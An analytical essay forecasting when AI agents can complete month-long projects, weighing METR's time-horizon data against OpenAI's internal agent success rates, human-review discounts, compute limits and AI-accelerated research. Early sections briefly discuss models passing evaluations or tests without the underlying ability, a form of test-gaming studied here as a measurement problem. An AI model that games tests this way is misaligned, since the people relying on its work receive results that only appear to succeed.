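A reviewer can usually tell within minutes whether a 17-line change is good, but much of the work at an AI company takes far longer to judge. METR's November 2026 update included some work of this kind alongside the longer tasks of TH2. Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding, according to the summary of the results in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026).

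In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how a model might pass without the ability being tested. No program can score a design on those grounds, and a flaw may appear only after someone has built and used the evaluation.

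Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Grading an argument presumably takes a person far less than a month, so length is unlikely to be the main obstacle. This weakens the case that, outside software, the time a task takes people indicates how hard it is for AI.

Neither result can be used to calculate how much to reduce the time horizon. One produced no useful designs, so there is no success rate to fit a curve to. The other measures a model's agreement with human graders, which isn't success or failure at a task of known length.

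The models' evaluation designs do seem to be improving. According to Newsroom America, they were "clearly below the bar" by METR's standard a year earlier, while those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". Apparently, a design can reach that level and still not be one that METR's staff would want to use. Two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, and Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

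Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. His reaction is a good reason not to read the TH2 horizon as a measure of general research ability, but it doesn't count against the trend on software tasks, which the same update confirmed.

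### A fixed delay or a widening gap?

Defenders of the forecast can accept all these discounts and still expect AI to complete month-long projects within a few years. If reviewers always reject the same share of passing solutions and the success curve keeps its shape, human review shortens the horizon by a constant factor and doesn't change its doubling time. A sevenfold discount then moves the date for a one-work-month horizon from mid-2027 to the spring of 2028. The discounts for messiness and human review also overlap, because one of the 16 messiness questions is whether a task needs more than automatic scoring. Multiplying them would count some difficulty twice.

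This reply fails if the discount grows, which it might because of how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning requires judging whether each attempt succeeded, and tests can do this for thousands of attempts with little effort. Newsroom America credits the method with gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Companies find the method harder to use when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded, as with a decision about what to research next. A model trained mainly against tests could keep getting better at passing them without learning much about what makes code easy to maintain.

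If the horizon measured by tests kept doubling every 3.6 months while the horizon under human review doubled every seven, the ratio between them would double about every seven and a half months. If the horizon under review started at one-seventh of the horizon measured by tests, it would reach a work-month in the autumn of 2029, almost a year and a half later than if the ratio stayed constant.

METR's maintainer study found that the models' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly under human review than under the tests. This is weak evidence of a widening gap, because a constant rejection rate would produce much the same result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63 of them 15 months later, a rise of about 35 percentage points. If reviewers had accepted 55% of each model's passing solutions, the share of issues with an accepted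 solution would have risen by only 19 points. The gap would then have grown by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR measured.

The evidence for slower growth under human review is also statistically fragile. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on SWE-bench at its release, the difference in growth shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, scores rose faster under human review than under tests. The horizon's doubling time under review could plausibly be anywhere from two months shorter to 158 months longer than under tests.

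The results up to 2025 are therefore consistent with a fixed penalty, and the comparison of messier and cleaner tasks is weak evidence for one. But that comparison ended in May 2025, before most of the recent growth in horizons, and the maintainers reviewed no work from models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Naam uses internal records from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work has since widened.

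For software that a competent reviewer can judge quickly, a delay of about a year is a better assumption than no delay or a collapse of the trend. Projects whose quality becomes clear only after months of use are much harder to forecast, because the delay has to be applied to a measured time horizon and nobody has measured one for that kind of work.

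## What do agents manage on real work inside companies?

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, without human help. This implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on the company's own work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. A gap of that size would delay the mid-2027 date for month-long projects by about 15 months. OpenAI and METR choose tasks and estimate human time differently, which probably explains only part of the gap.

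### OpenAI's records

In late 2026, OpenAI published two reports on its researchers' use of coding agents. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out in September. For this report, the company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them between January and July. The company grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

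Success rates generally rose, but researchers often had to step in. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. METR measures time horizons with agents working alone, so these assisted successes aren't comparable with its results. Assisted success helps explain how OpenAI could announce in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works on well-defined tasks under human direction. It can do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

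The second report, which came out in November and is also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates without human intervention:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its method for this comparison. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise alone doesn't show that the agents improved.

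Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second result as a 75% failure rate, but agents may have completed some of the other 75% after a researcher stepped in.

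A month-long software project is much more like writing serving code than watching a training run, so the averages for each task length may overstate how well agents would do on engineering projects.

### From success rates to a horizon

Two success rates are just enough to fit METR's logistic curve. If we represent each band by the geometric mean of its ends, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, OpenAI's figures imply these horizons:

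| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew only a little more slowly than METR's, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The 50% result is more reliable because agents' October success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, 46%, is close to 50%. Neither band has a success rate near 80%, so the 80% horizon depends on extending the curve to much shorter tasks. If that October rate had been 48%, the estimated 80% horizon would be 26 minutes and its doubling time would be under seven months.

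We can also check the growth without fitting a curve. In October, agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). So if the tasks were otherwise similar, the length of task that agents could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

### How Naam compares benchmarks with real work

Naam argues that forecasters should now rely on records like these instead of extrapolating from benchmarks. He compares the 80% horizon on METR's tasks, which he estimates from ECI scores using the conversion described earlier, with the 80% horizon on a company's own work. The ratio between them shows how many times longer the benchmark horizon is.

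Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best models on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours on METR's scale. This is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times his estimate for Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that the two published bands imply.

Those ratios compare each company's agents with the strongest model available. When Naam uses the ECI scores of the companies' own models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. If the internal horizons are the same in both comparisons, the companies' models would have 80% horizons of six to seven hours on METR's scale. This is plausible for GPT-6 Astra, because its 50% horizon is about 40 hours and 80% horizons have usually been four to ten times shorter than 50% horizons.

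Naam takes the Google figure from the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, and that humans remain involved even where some components are becoming automated. This is consistent with a short internal horizon.

The delay rule converts each ratio into months:

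| Comparison | Ratio | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon and OpenAI's | 18 | 15 months | 29 months |
| Naam's 80% ratio, OpenAI's own models | 33 | 18 months | 35 months |
| Naam's 80% ratio, Google's own models | 41 | 19 months | 38 months |
| Best model at 80%, against OpenAI's work | 133 | 25 months | 49 months |
| Best model at 80%, against Google's work | 177 | 27 months | 52 months |

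At the latest pace on METR's tasks, the 80% horizon would reach a work-month between February and July 2028. Naam's matched ratios move that to between August 2029 and early 2030. The delay is long, but much shorter than a 33-fold or 41-fold error might suggest, because an error of that size equals only about five doublings.

### How much of the gap is real?

#### Whose time is it?

METR times people who are new to the code, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes OpenAI's bands as the time its own researchers would need. Researchers usually know the surrounding code already. In METR's small test on its own repository, outsiders took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers, even on very short jobs.

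If OpenAI's estimates are insiders' times and newcomers there would need the same extra time, a 12-minute task would count as roughly 75 to 105 minutes on METR's scale. This alone would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about four or five. At 50% success, the ratio would fall only from 18 to about 11, because an hour or so of learning the code lengthens a two-hour task proportionally far less than a 12-minute one.

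We don't know whether the estimates work this way, and four pairs of times from METR's repository are weak evidence about OpenAI's. But the correction shows why an 80% horizon measured in minutes is a poor basis for comparison.

#### Impossible tasks

Another objection, which Naam discusses, is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. By contrast, humans completed most of the tasks in METR's original suite, so few of those can be impossible.

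Impossible tasks, like broken tasks in a benchmark, lower measured horizons most at high success rates. Suppose a fifth of the tasks in both of OpenAI's October bands were impossible. On the remaining tasks, the success rates would be 57.5% and about 44%, which imply a 50% horizon of just over four hours and an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to about 12, and the delay from 18 months to 13.

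The figure of a fifth is only an illustration, because nobody has counted the impossible tasks. OpenAI's researchers also haven't attempted a sample of the delegated tasks themselves. Doing so would show how often a person succeeds in the estimated time.

The classifier, however, could bias the published success rates upward. It counts only tasks with a clear outcome, and these are probably tidier than the ones it leaves out. If agents do worse on tasks whose outcome is hard to determine, the rates are too high for research work as a whole.

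#### Converting the index

ECI's predictions for individual models have differed from METR's measurements by up to a factor of about two. An error of that size moves a date by less than four months and is too small to explain a 33-fold gap.

METR has measured GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon directly, so calculating the gap at 50% success doesn't require the conversion. If METR's estimates of human time for long tasks are twice the true length, that gap is a factor of nine instead of 18.

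Some readers also suspect that Anthropic is far ahead of other companies, and that data from OpenAI and Google therefore understate what the best agents can do. This is a fair objection to the ratios of 133 and 177, but not to the matched ones. Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates. It estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, The Rundown AI reports. A task counts as led by Claude if the model does most of it from a broad prompt while people supervise, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The rise suggests rapid progress, but it can't be converted into a time horizon.

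#### What remains

If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long insiders would take, and a fifth of its tasks are impossible, its 50% horizon would rise to between five and six hours on METR's scale. METR's 40 hours would still be seven or eight times as long.

The remaining gap is about the same size as the sevenfold discount that METR found when maintainers reviewed code from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two probably share some causes, since real tasks at a company also have to satisfy people and fit existing code. Adding both delays to a forecast would therefore probably count those causes twice. METR's results were also closer to OpenAI's on tasks that call for judgment than on automatically scored software tasks, so the disagreement is due more to the kind of work tested than to which organization tested it.

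### Is the gap widening?

Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implies. If he is right, the delay would lengthen with each future doubling.

The two published bands give this some support. In the seven months from March to October, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows almost fourfold. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, so the gap would have widened by about half. At 80% success, the gap would have tripled.

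The forecast depends heavily on which success rate we extrapolate. OpenAI's 50% horizon would have to double 6.2 more times to reach a work-month, which would take until the spring of 2029 at five months per doubling. Its 80% horizon would have to double more than nine times, which would take until about 2041 at 19 months per doubling. The 2041 date deserves very little weight, because a change of two percentage points in one of the October success rates would bring it forward by roughly a decade.

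Changes in what researchers delegate could also make the gap appear to grow or shrink. METR gives every model the same tasks, while researchers choose which tasks to hand over. In September, OpenAI said that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks than before. If the tasks within each band also became harder, success rates would have risen more slowly than the agents' abilities, and the gap would have widened less than it appears to have.

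A change in the mix of work could instead have raised the average success rate. Monitoring training runs was one of the uses that grew most between January and August, and agents later succeeded at it more often than at any other kind of work. If an agent succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, moving from only serving code to a mix with about two in five tasks in monitoring would raise its average by 21 percentage points, from 25% to 46%, without any improvement in its abilities. This example is extreme, but it shows how a change in the mix could produce nearly all of the observed rise.

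OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by rerunning a fixed sample of its March tasks with its October agents. Until it does, the growth of the internal horizon is much less certain than its level. A widening gap at 50% success is plausible, but the tasks changed over the seven months, so the data don't establish it.

### Do longer horizons make developers faster?

In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI on. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

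The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had horizons of up to about an hour on METR's tasks. The slowdown is consistent with those measurements because these developers were experts on their own projects. They also spent time writing instructions, waiting for results and checking them, and they often rejected or rewrote the output.

METR presented newer data on developer speed in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect, but the results probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI likely helps most on those tasks.

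The returning developers went from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less, so AI-assisted work became about 1.45 times as fast relative to work without AI. The wide intervals make this figure very rough. During 2025, the 50% horizon on METR's tasks grew about fivefold. The two figures measure different things, but a large increase in the horizon can clearly coincide with a modest change in how quickly people finish their work.

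OpenAI's researchers now use agents far more heavily than those developers did. In mid-August 2026, the research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI reports that by October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. The median researcher's daily use cost $2,400 at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. EconoTimes notes that part of the recent increase may reflect a move to more expensive models.

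Agent running time doesn't measure how much useful research agents produce. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which makes more experiments possible even without agents. In interviews, researchers complained about agents' poor research judgment and about "AI slop". They attributed the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed to people, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

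The researchers value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. This suggests a much larger benefit than METR's trials found, and the agents of late 2026 are far better than those of 2025. But the developers in the first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so a survey is weak evidence of how much faster the work gets done.

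## What could slow the trend down or speed it up?

Time horizons have doubled every few months while AI companies kept adding computing power and researchers and improving their training methods. If one of these stops, something else, such as AI doing more of the research, will have to make up the difference for the trend to continue.

A change in the growth rate shifts the forecast date more when the target is further away. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach a work-month if horizons grew at half, the same or twice their latest pace from now on. It uses three starting points: METR's 40 hours, that figure after the sevenfold discount for human review, and just over two hours on OpenAI's own tasks, where the horizon has doubled about every five months.

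| Starting point | Half the pace | Latest pace | Twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | February 2028 | July 2027 | March 2027 |
| METR's tasks, with the review discount | October 2029 | May 2028 | August 2027 |
| OpenAI's own tasks | December 2031 | May 2029 | February 2028 |

The dates span less than a year on METR's tasks and nearly four years on OpenAI's.

### Slower growth in computing power

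Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that horizons grow in proportion to computing power, or compute. In their model, the horizon depends on *effective compute*, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling the efficiency is worth as much as doubling the computation. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, the result is:

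*horizon growth = γ × (1 + r) × compute growth*

Growth here means doublings per year. *γ* is the number of times the horizon doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and *r* is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in experimental compute. The researchers put *γ* at 0.454 and *r* at about 0.95, so each doubling of compute brings almost 0.9 doublings of the horizon. If both values stay constant, halving the growth of compute makes the horizon take twice as long to double.

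The researchers checked whether *γ* is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, though it levelled off slightly for the largest models. The researchers inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't consider the test decisive.

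They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and the date for one at 80% success to seven years later than a simple extrapolation gives. Harder targets are delayed longer because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown.

These dates were calculated from an initial doubling time of seven months, and horizons have since grown much faster. At the latest pace, the horizon on METR's tasks would reach a work-month before the projected slowdown begins. A slowdown could still delay progress on real work. If the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks grew half as fast from the start of 2028, it would reach a work-month in the autumn of 2030 instead of the spring of 2029.

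Revenue is an indirect sign of whether companies can keep buying compute. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. These figures give no reason to expect the slowdown early.

The model does less well at explaining why horizons began to grow faster. OpenAI's compute and horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year, or one doubling every seven months. For horizons to double every 3.6 months, compute would have to grow about tenfold a year. Yet METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Either training methods improved unusually quickly, or research labour matters more than the model assumes. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute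 alone limits algorithmic progress, so their forecast excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development.

### A temporary burst from reinforcement learning

The commentary on TH1.1 that predicted a slowdown for 2026 or 2027 attributes the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which began as such a small part of training that companies could expand it very cheaply. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the whole budget by only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the budget by a further 83%, and a third makes it five and a half times larger. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as companies' total compute.

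On this account, the burst leaves a lasting gain even after growth slows. If horizons double every three and a half months for two years, they double almost seven times, compared with about three and a half times on the old trend. They end up roughly ten times longer than they would have been, a level the old trend would have taken another two years to reach.

Toby Ord's work gives another reason to expect a slowdown. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he found that models gain much less from extra reinforcement learning than from extra compute for learning to predict text or for running the finished model. He also attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to models' use of far more compute each time they run. If so, further growth depends partly on how much users will pay for each task.

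Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, which shows no return to the old trend. But the commentary's author expected growth to slow gradually in 2026 and to return fully to the seven-month doubling time only in 2027. If the doubling time had averaged five months, the horizon would have reached 26 hours by November, and METR would have measured it as 40 hours if its time estimates for the TH2 tasks were about 50% too long. The prediction for 2026 therefore looks wrong, but the evidence is not conclusive, and it is too early to judge the prediction for 2027.

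### Rising costs

A longer horizon has little commercial value if an agent costs more than the person it replaces. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divides the cost of a task at an agent's 50% horizon by the time the task takes a human. This gives an hourly cost to compare with a software engineer's wage, which he puts at $120 an hour.

He estimated these costs from a METR chart that shows how each agent's horizon grows as its spending limit rises. Every agent eventually reaches a point where more spending barely helps. At its most economical, Grok 4 cost 40 cents per hour of human work, but this rose to $13 near its limit. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at best and $350 an hour for tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half. At that rate, one attempt at a month-long project would cost about $58,000, compared with $20,000 for the engineer, and half the attempts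 would fail.

Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, agents will become affordable for a given task some time after they can first do it. He also notes that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, so those estimates may be several times too high.

METR's records of the tokens used in each run suggest much lower costs. At list prices, recent models complete tasks near their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share has not risen as horizons have grown. Even if a success counts only when it costs less than 1/32 of the human price, horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024.

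The two estimates differ partly because Ord's method uses the spending limit for a whole set of tasks. A higher limit lets an agent complete some expensive tasks well beyond its 50% horizon, and these successes lengthen the horizon. Ord then takes this limit, which is high because of the long tasks, and divides it by the much shorter horizon. For GPT-5, he uses a limit of more than $10 for tasks of one to two hours, although the model's successful runs on such tasks cost a median of $1.29.

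The token records are better evidence about cost, but they are biased too. Agents may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap, and failed runs also cost money. The data don't cover month-long projects. If the 3% figure held for those projects, an attempt would cost about $600, and checking the result would be the main expense. Heavy use of agents is already expensive in total. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth a day, two and a half times the engineer's daily wage, but nobody has shown how many hours of human work that spending replaces.

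### Why growth could speed up

Time horizons could start growing faster without any change in the inputs if long tasks require few skills beyond those needed for medium-length ones, as the AI Futures Project argues. METR's measurements are too imprecise to confirm this.

AI could also speed up the research that improves AI. The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

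#### What METR found at Anthropic

For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

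Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall conclusion, that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, also draws on evidence it could not publish.

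METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that AI could soon do so. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

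Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said it aimed to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

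#### Cotra's reading

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each used to double effective compute once a year, for a total of two doublings a year. To reach four without adding compute any faster, algorithms must contribute three doublings a year, triple their earlier rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times, partly because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

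Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experimental compute matter equally:

*algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)*

If experimental compute is fixed, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain of about 12-fold.

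The staff reports add little support because such impressions proved unreliable in METR's first developer trial. The calculation is also very sensitive to the starting figure. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found across all developers, algorithmic progress must rise 1.8-fold, which requires just over three times as much labour.

That is closer to an estimate by Kwa (2026), who used Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all his economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. The estimate is a lower bound and his personal opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

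Cotra is more concerned that the gain could compound, with better AI speeding up the research that produces the next AI. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. AI would then move quickly past the point where it can complete month-long software projects.

#### Is AI really the cause?

The same acceleration could have come from Anthropic's late adoption of reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued into 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI accounted for most of the doubling in the pace of progress in 2024, after it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace of progress also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.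 On this view, Anthropic has had the same one-off speed-up as OpenAI, about a year later.

This explanation fits METR's smaller estimate for all developers, and METR thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. But METR attributes most of the *current* acceleration to AI after seeing evidence that wasn't available to nostalgebraist, and the public data aren't enough to settle the question.

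The shape of the change is also uncertain. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph, which includes some of Anthropic's unreleased models. dprkay found that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data well. Growth would still have sped up, but by less than METR's central estimate.

METR's time horizons also suggest a smaller change, since they show no clear second speed-up. The earlier pace on TH1.1 was a doubling every 4.3 months. At 1.9 times that pace, horizons would have grown from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours to about 200 hours by November 2026, and at 1.4 times, to about 75 hours. METR measured about 40 hours, so a forecaster who uses METR's latest doubling time shouldn't halve it because of the Anthropic result.

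#### Could compute still hold AI back?

METR's finding is evidence against assuming, as Whitfill and colleagues' forecast does, that research labour hardly matters. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if compute were such a strict limit, progress could not have doubled without faster growth in compute. This holds only if growth in Anthropic's experimental compute didn't speed up either, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute.

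Davidson still thinks compute could cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover or use them without more computing power. METR did not find a bottleneck, which counts slightly against these limits, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did, but thinks the evidence on whether progress would then keep accelerating "could still go either way".

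## Can a month-long project be split into tasks agents already handle?

Some month-long projects can be split into tasks agents already handle. If a project divides into short pieces whose results are easy to check, agents could complete it before METR measures a one-month time horizon. The main limits are how many errors the checks miss and how long the largest indivisible piece is. Projects with a fixed specification and good tests are the best candidates.

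### The argument

A month-long engineering project usually consists of many smaller jobs. An online shop, for example, needs a login page, a stock list and a checkout. METR leaves out tasks that can be trivially split into smaller ones, so its time horizon may understate what agents can do on projects that can be split this way.

Cotra argued in her March 2026 post that longer software tasks are easier to divide among people. People can't usefully share a one-hour task such as debugging a failing test, because each action depends on the one before. A day-long task, such as writing a simple browser game, is awkward to split because the parts keep affecting one another. But several people can share a month-long project if they first write a design document, and projects that take years nearly always have to be shared. Cotra suspects that many large projects are really "a bunch of few-week tasks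 in a trenchcoat".

If a month-long project can be split into tasks agents already handle, the time horizon becomes less meaningful at around 100 hours, or a few weeks of work. An agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing the work and others doing the pieces.

The full post, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also describes a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. On METR's tasks so far, this "team time" has been close to the time one person needs. On longer projects it should grow more slowly than one person's time, in which case the ordinary horizon would soon start growing faster than exponentially. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no such change, but this is only weak evidence against the idea because the horizon was still about 40 hours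 and METR's tasks are hard to split.

Cotra herself doubts that splitting will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers need no wider understanding of it might, she suggests, take two months. The agent would then need a two-month horizon instead of a six-month one. In general, the horizon has to cover the longest piece, including the planning, so the delay rule works in reverse:

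*months gained = D × log₂(project length / longest piece)*

If the longest piece of a 167-hour project takes a third of the total, or about 56 hours, METR's trend would reach that length in January 2027, nearly six months before it reaches the full 167 hours. If the longest piece takes eight hours, the horizon is already long enough, and success depends on whether an agent can get every piece right.

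### Why the checker matters most

Suppose a project consists of 160 one-hour subtasks and an agent does each correctly 95% of the time. That rate is plausible on METR's tasks, since an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at about 97% of one-hour tasks, using the slope from the earlier worked example.

| After each subtask | Chance that all 160 are correct |
|---|---|
| No checking | 0.03% |
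| Perfect checker, up to three attempts | 98% |
| Checker misses one error in ten, retries as needed | 43% |
| Checker misses one error in 100, retries as needed | 92% |

Without checking, the chance that all 160 subtasks are correct is 0.95^160. With a perfect checker, a subtask fails only if all three attempts fail, which has a 1 in 8,000 chance. In the third case, 95% of attempts are correct, 0.5% are wrong but accepted, and the agent repeats the rest. About 0.52% of accepted subtasks are therefore wrong, so the chance that all 160 are correct is 0.9948^160, or 43%.

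More attempts can't remove an error that the checker has accepted. The share of accepted pieces that are wrong is roughly the agent's error rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate, so halving either rate roughly halves that share. But a project's owner can write better tests today, without waiting what may be months for a more accurate agent.

The scoring programs METR uses would not be good enough by themselves. METR's review found that at least 16% of the results they accepted were bad. At that rate, a project made up of 20 long tasks would have 20 good results only 3% of the time.

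All these figures assume that attempts are independent, which is too optimistic because there are some tasks that agents fail on every attempt. If 1% of the one-hour subtasks were impossible for the agent, four projects in five would contain at least one of them, and the 98% in the table would fall to about 20%.

The calculation also assumes that one subtask's success doesn't affect another's. If errors cluster, perhaps because an agent misreads a requirement that affects ten subtasks, more projects will have no errors for the same overall error rate. In the table, a project fails if any subtask is wrong, although most software is useful despite some bugs. A project with a 43% chance of being perfect has, on average, less than one bad subtask.

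Agents with a lower starting success rate need more attempts at each subtask. OpenAI's two published October success rates imply that its agents would complete about 63% of one-hour tasks in the company's own work. Even with a perfect checker and independent attempts, a 98% chance of completing the whole project would require up to nine attempts per subtask instead of three.

### A million steps without an error

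Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme form of splitting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. When a single model writes out the whole solution, the success rate collapses beyond five or six disks.

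MAKER made a fresh request to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each request until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

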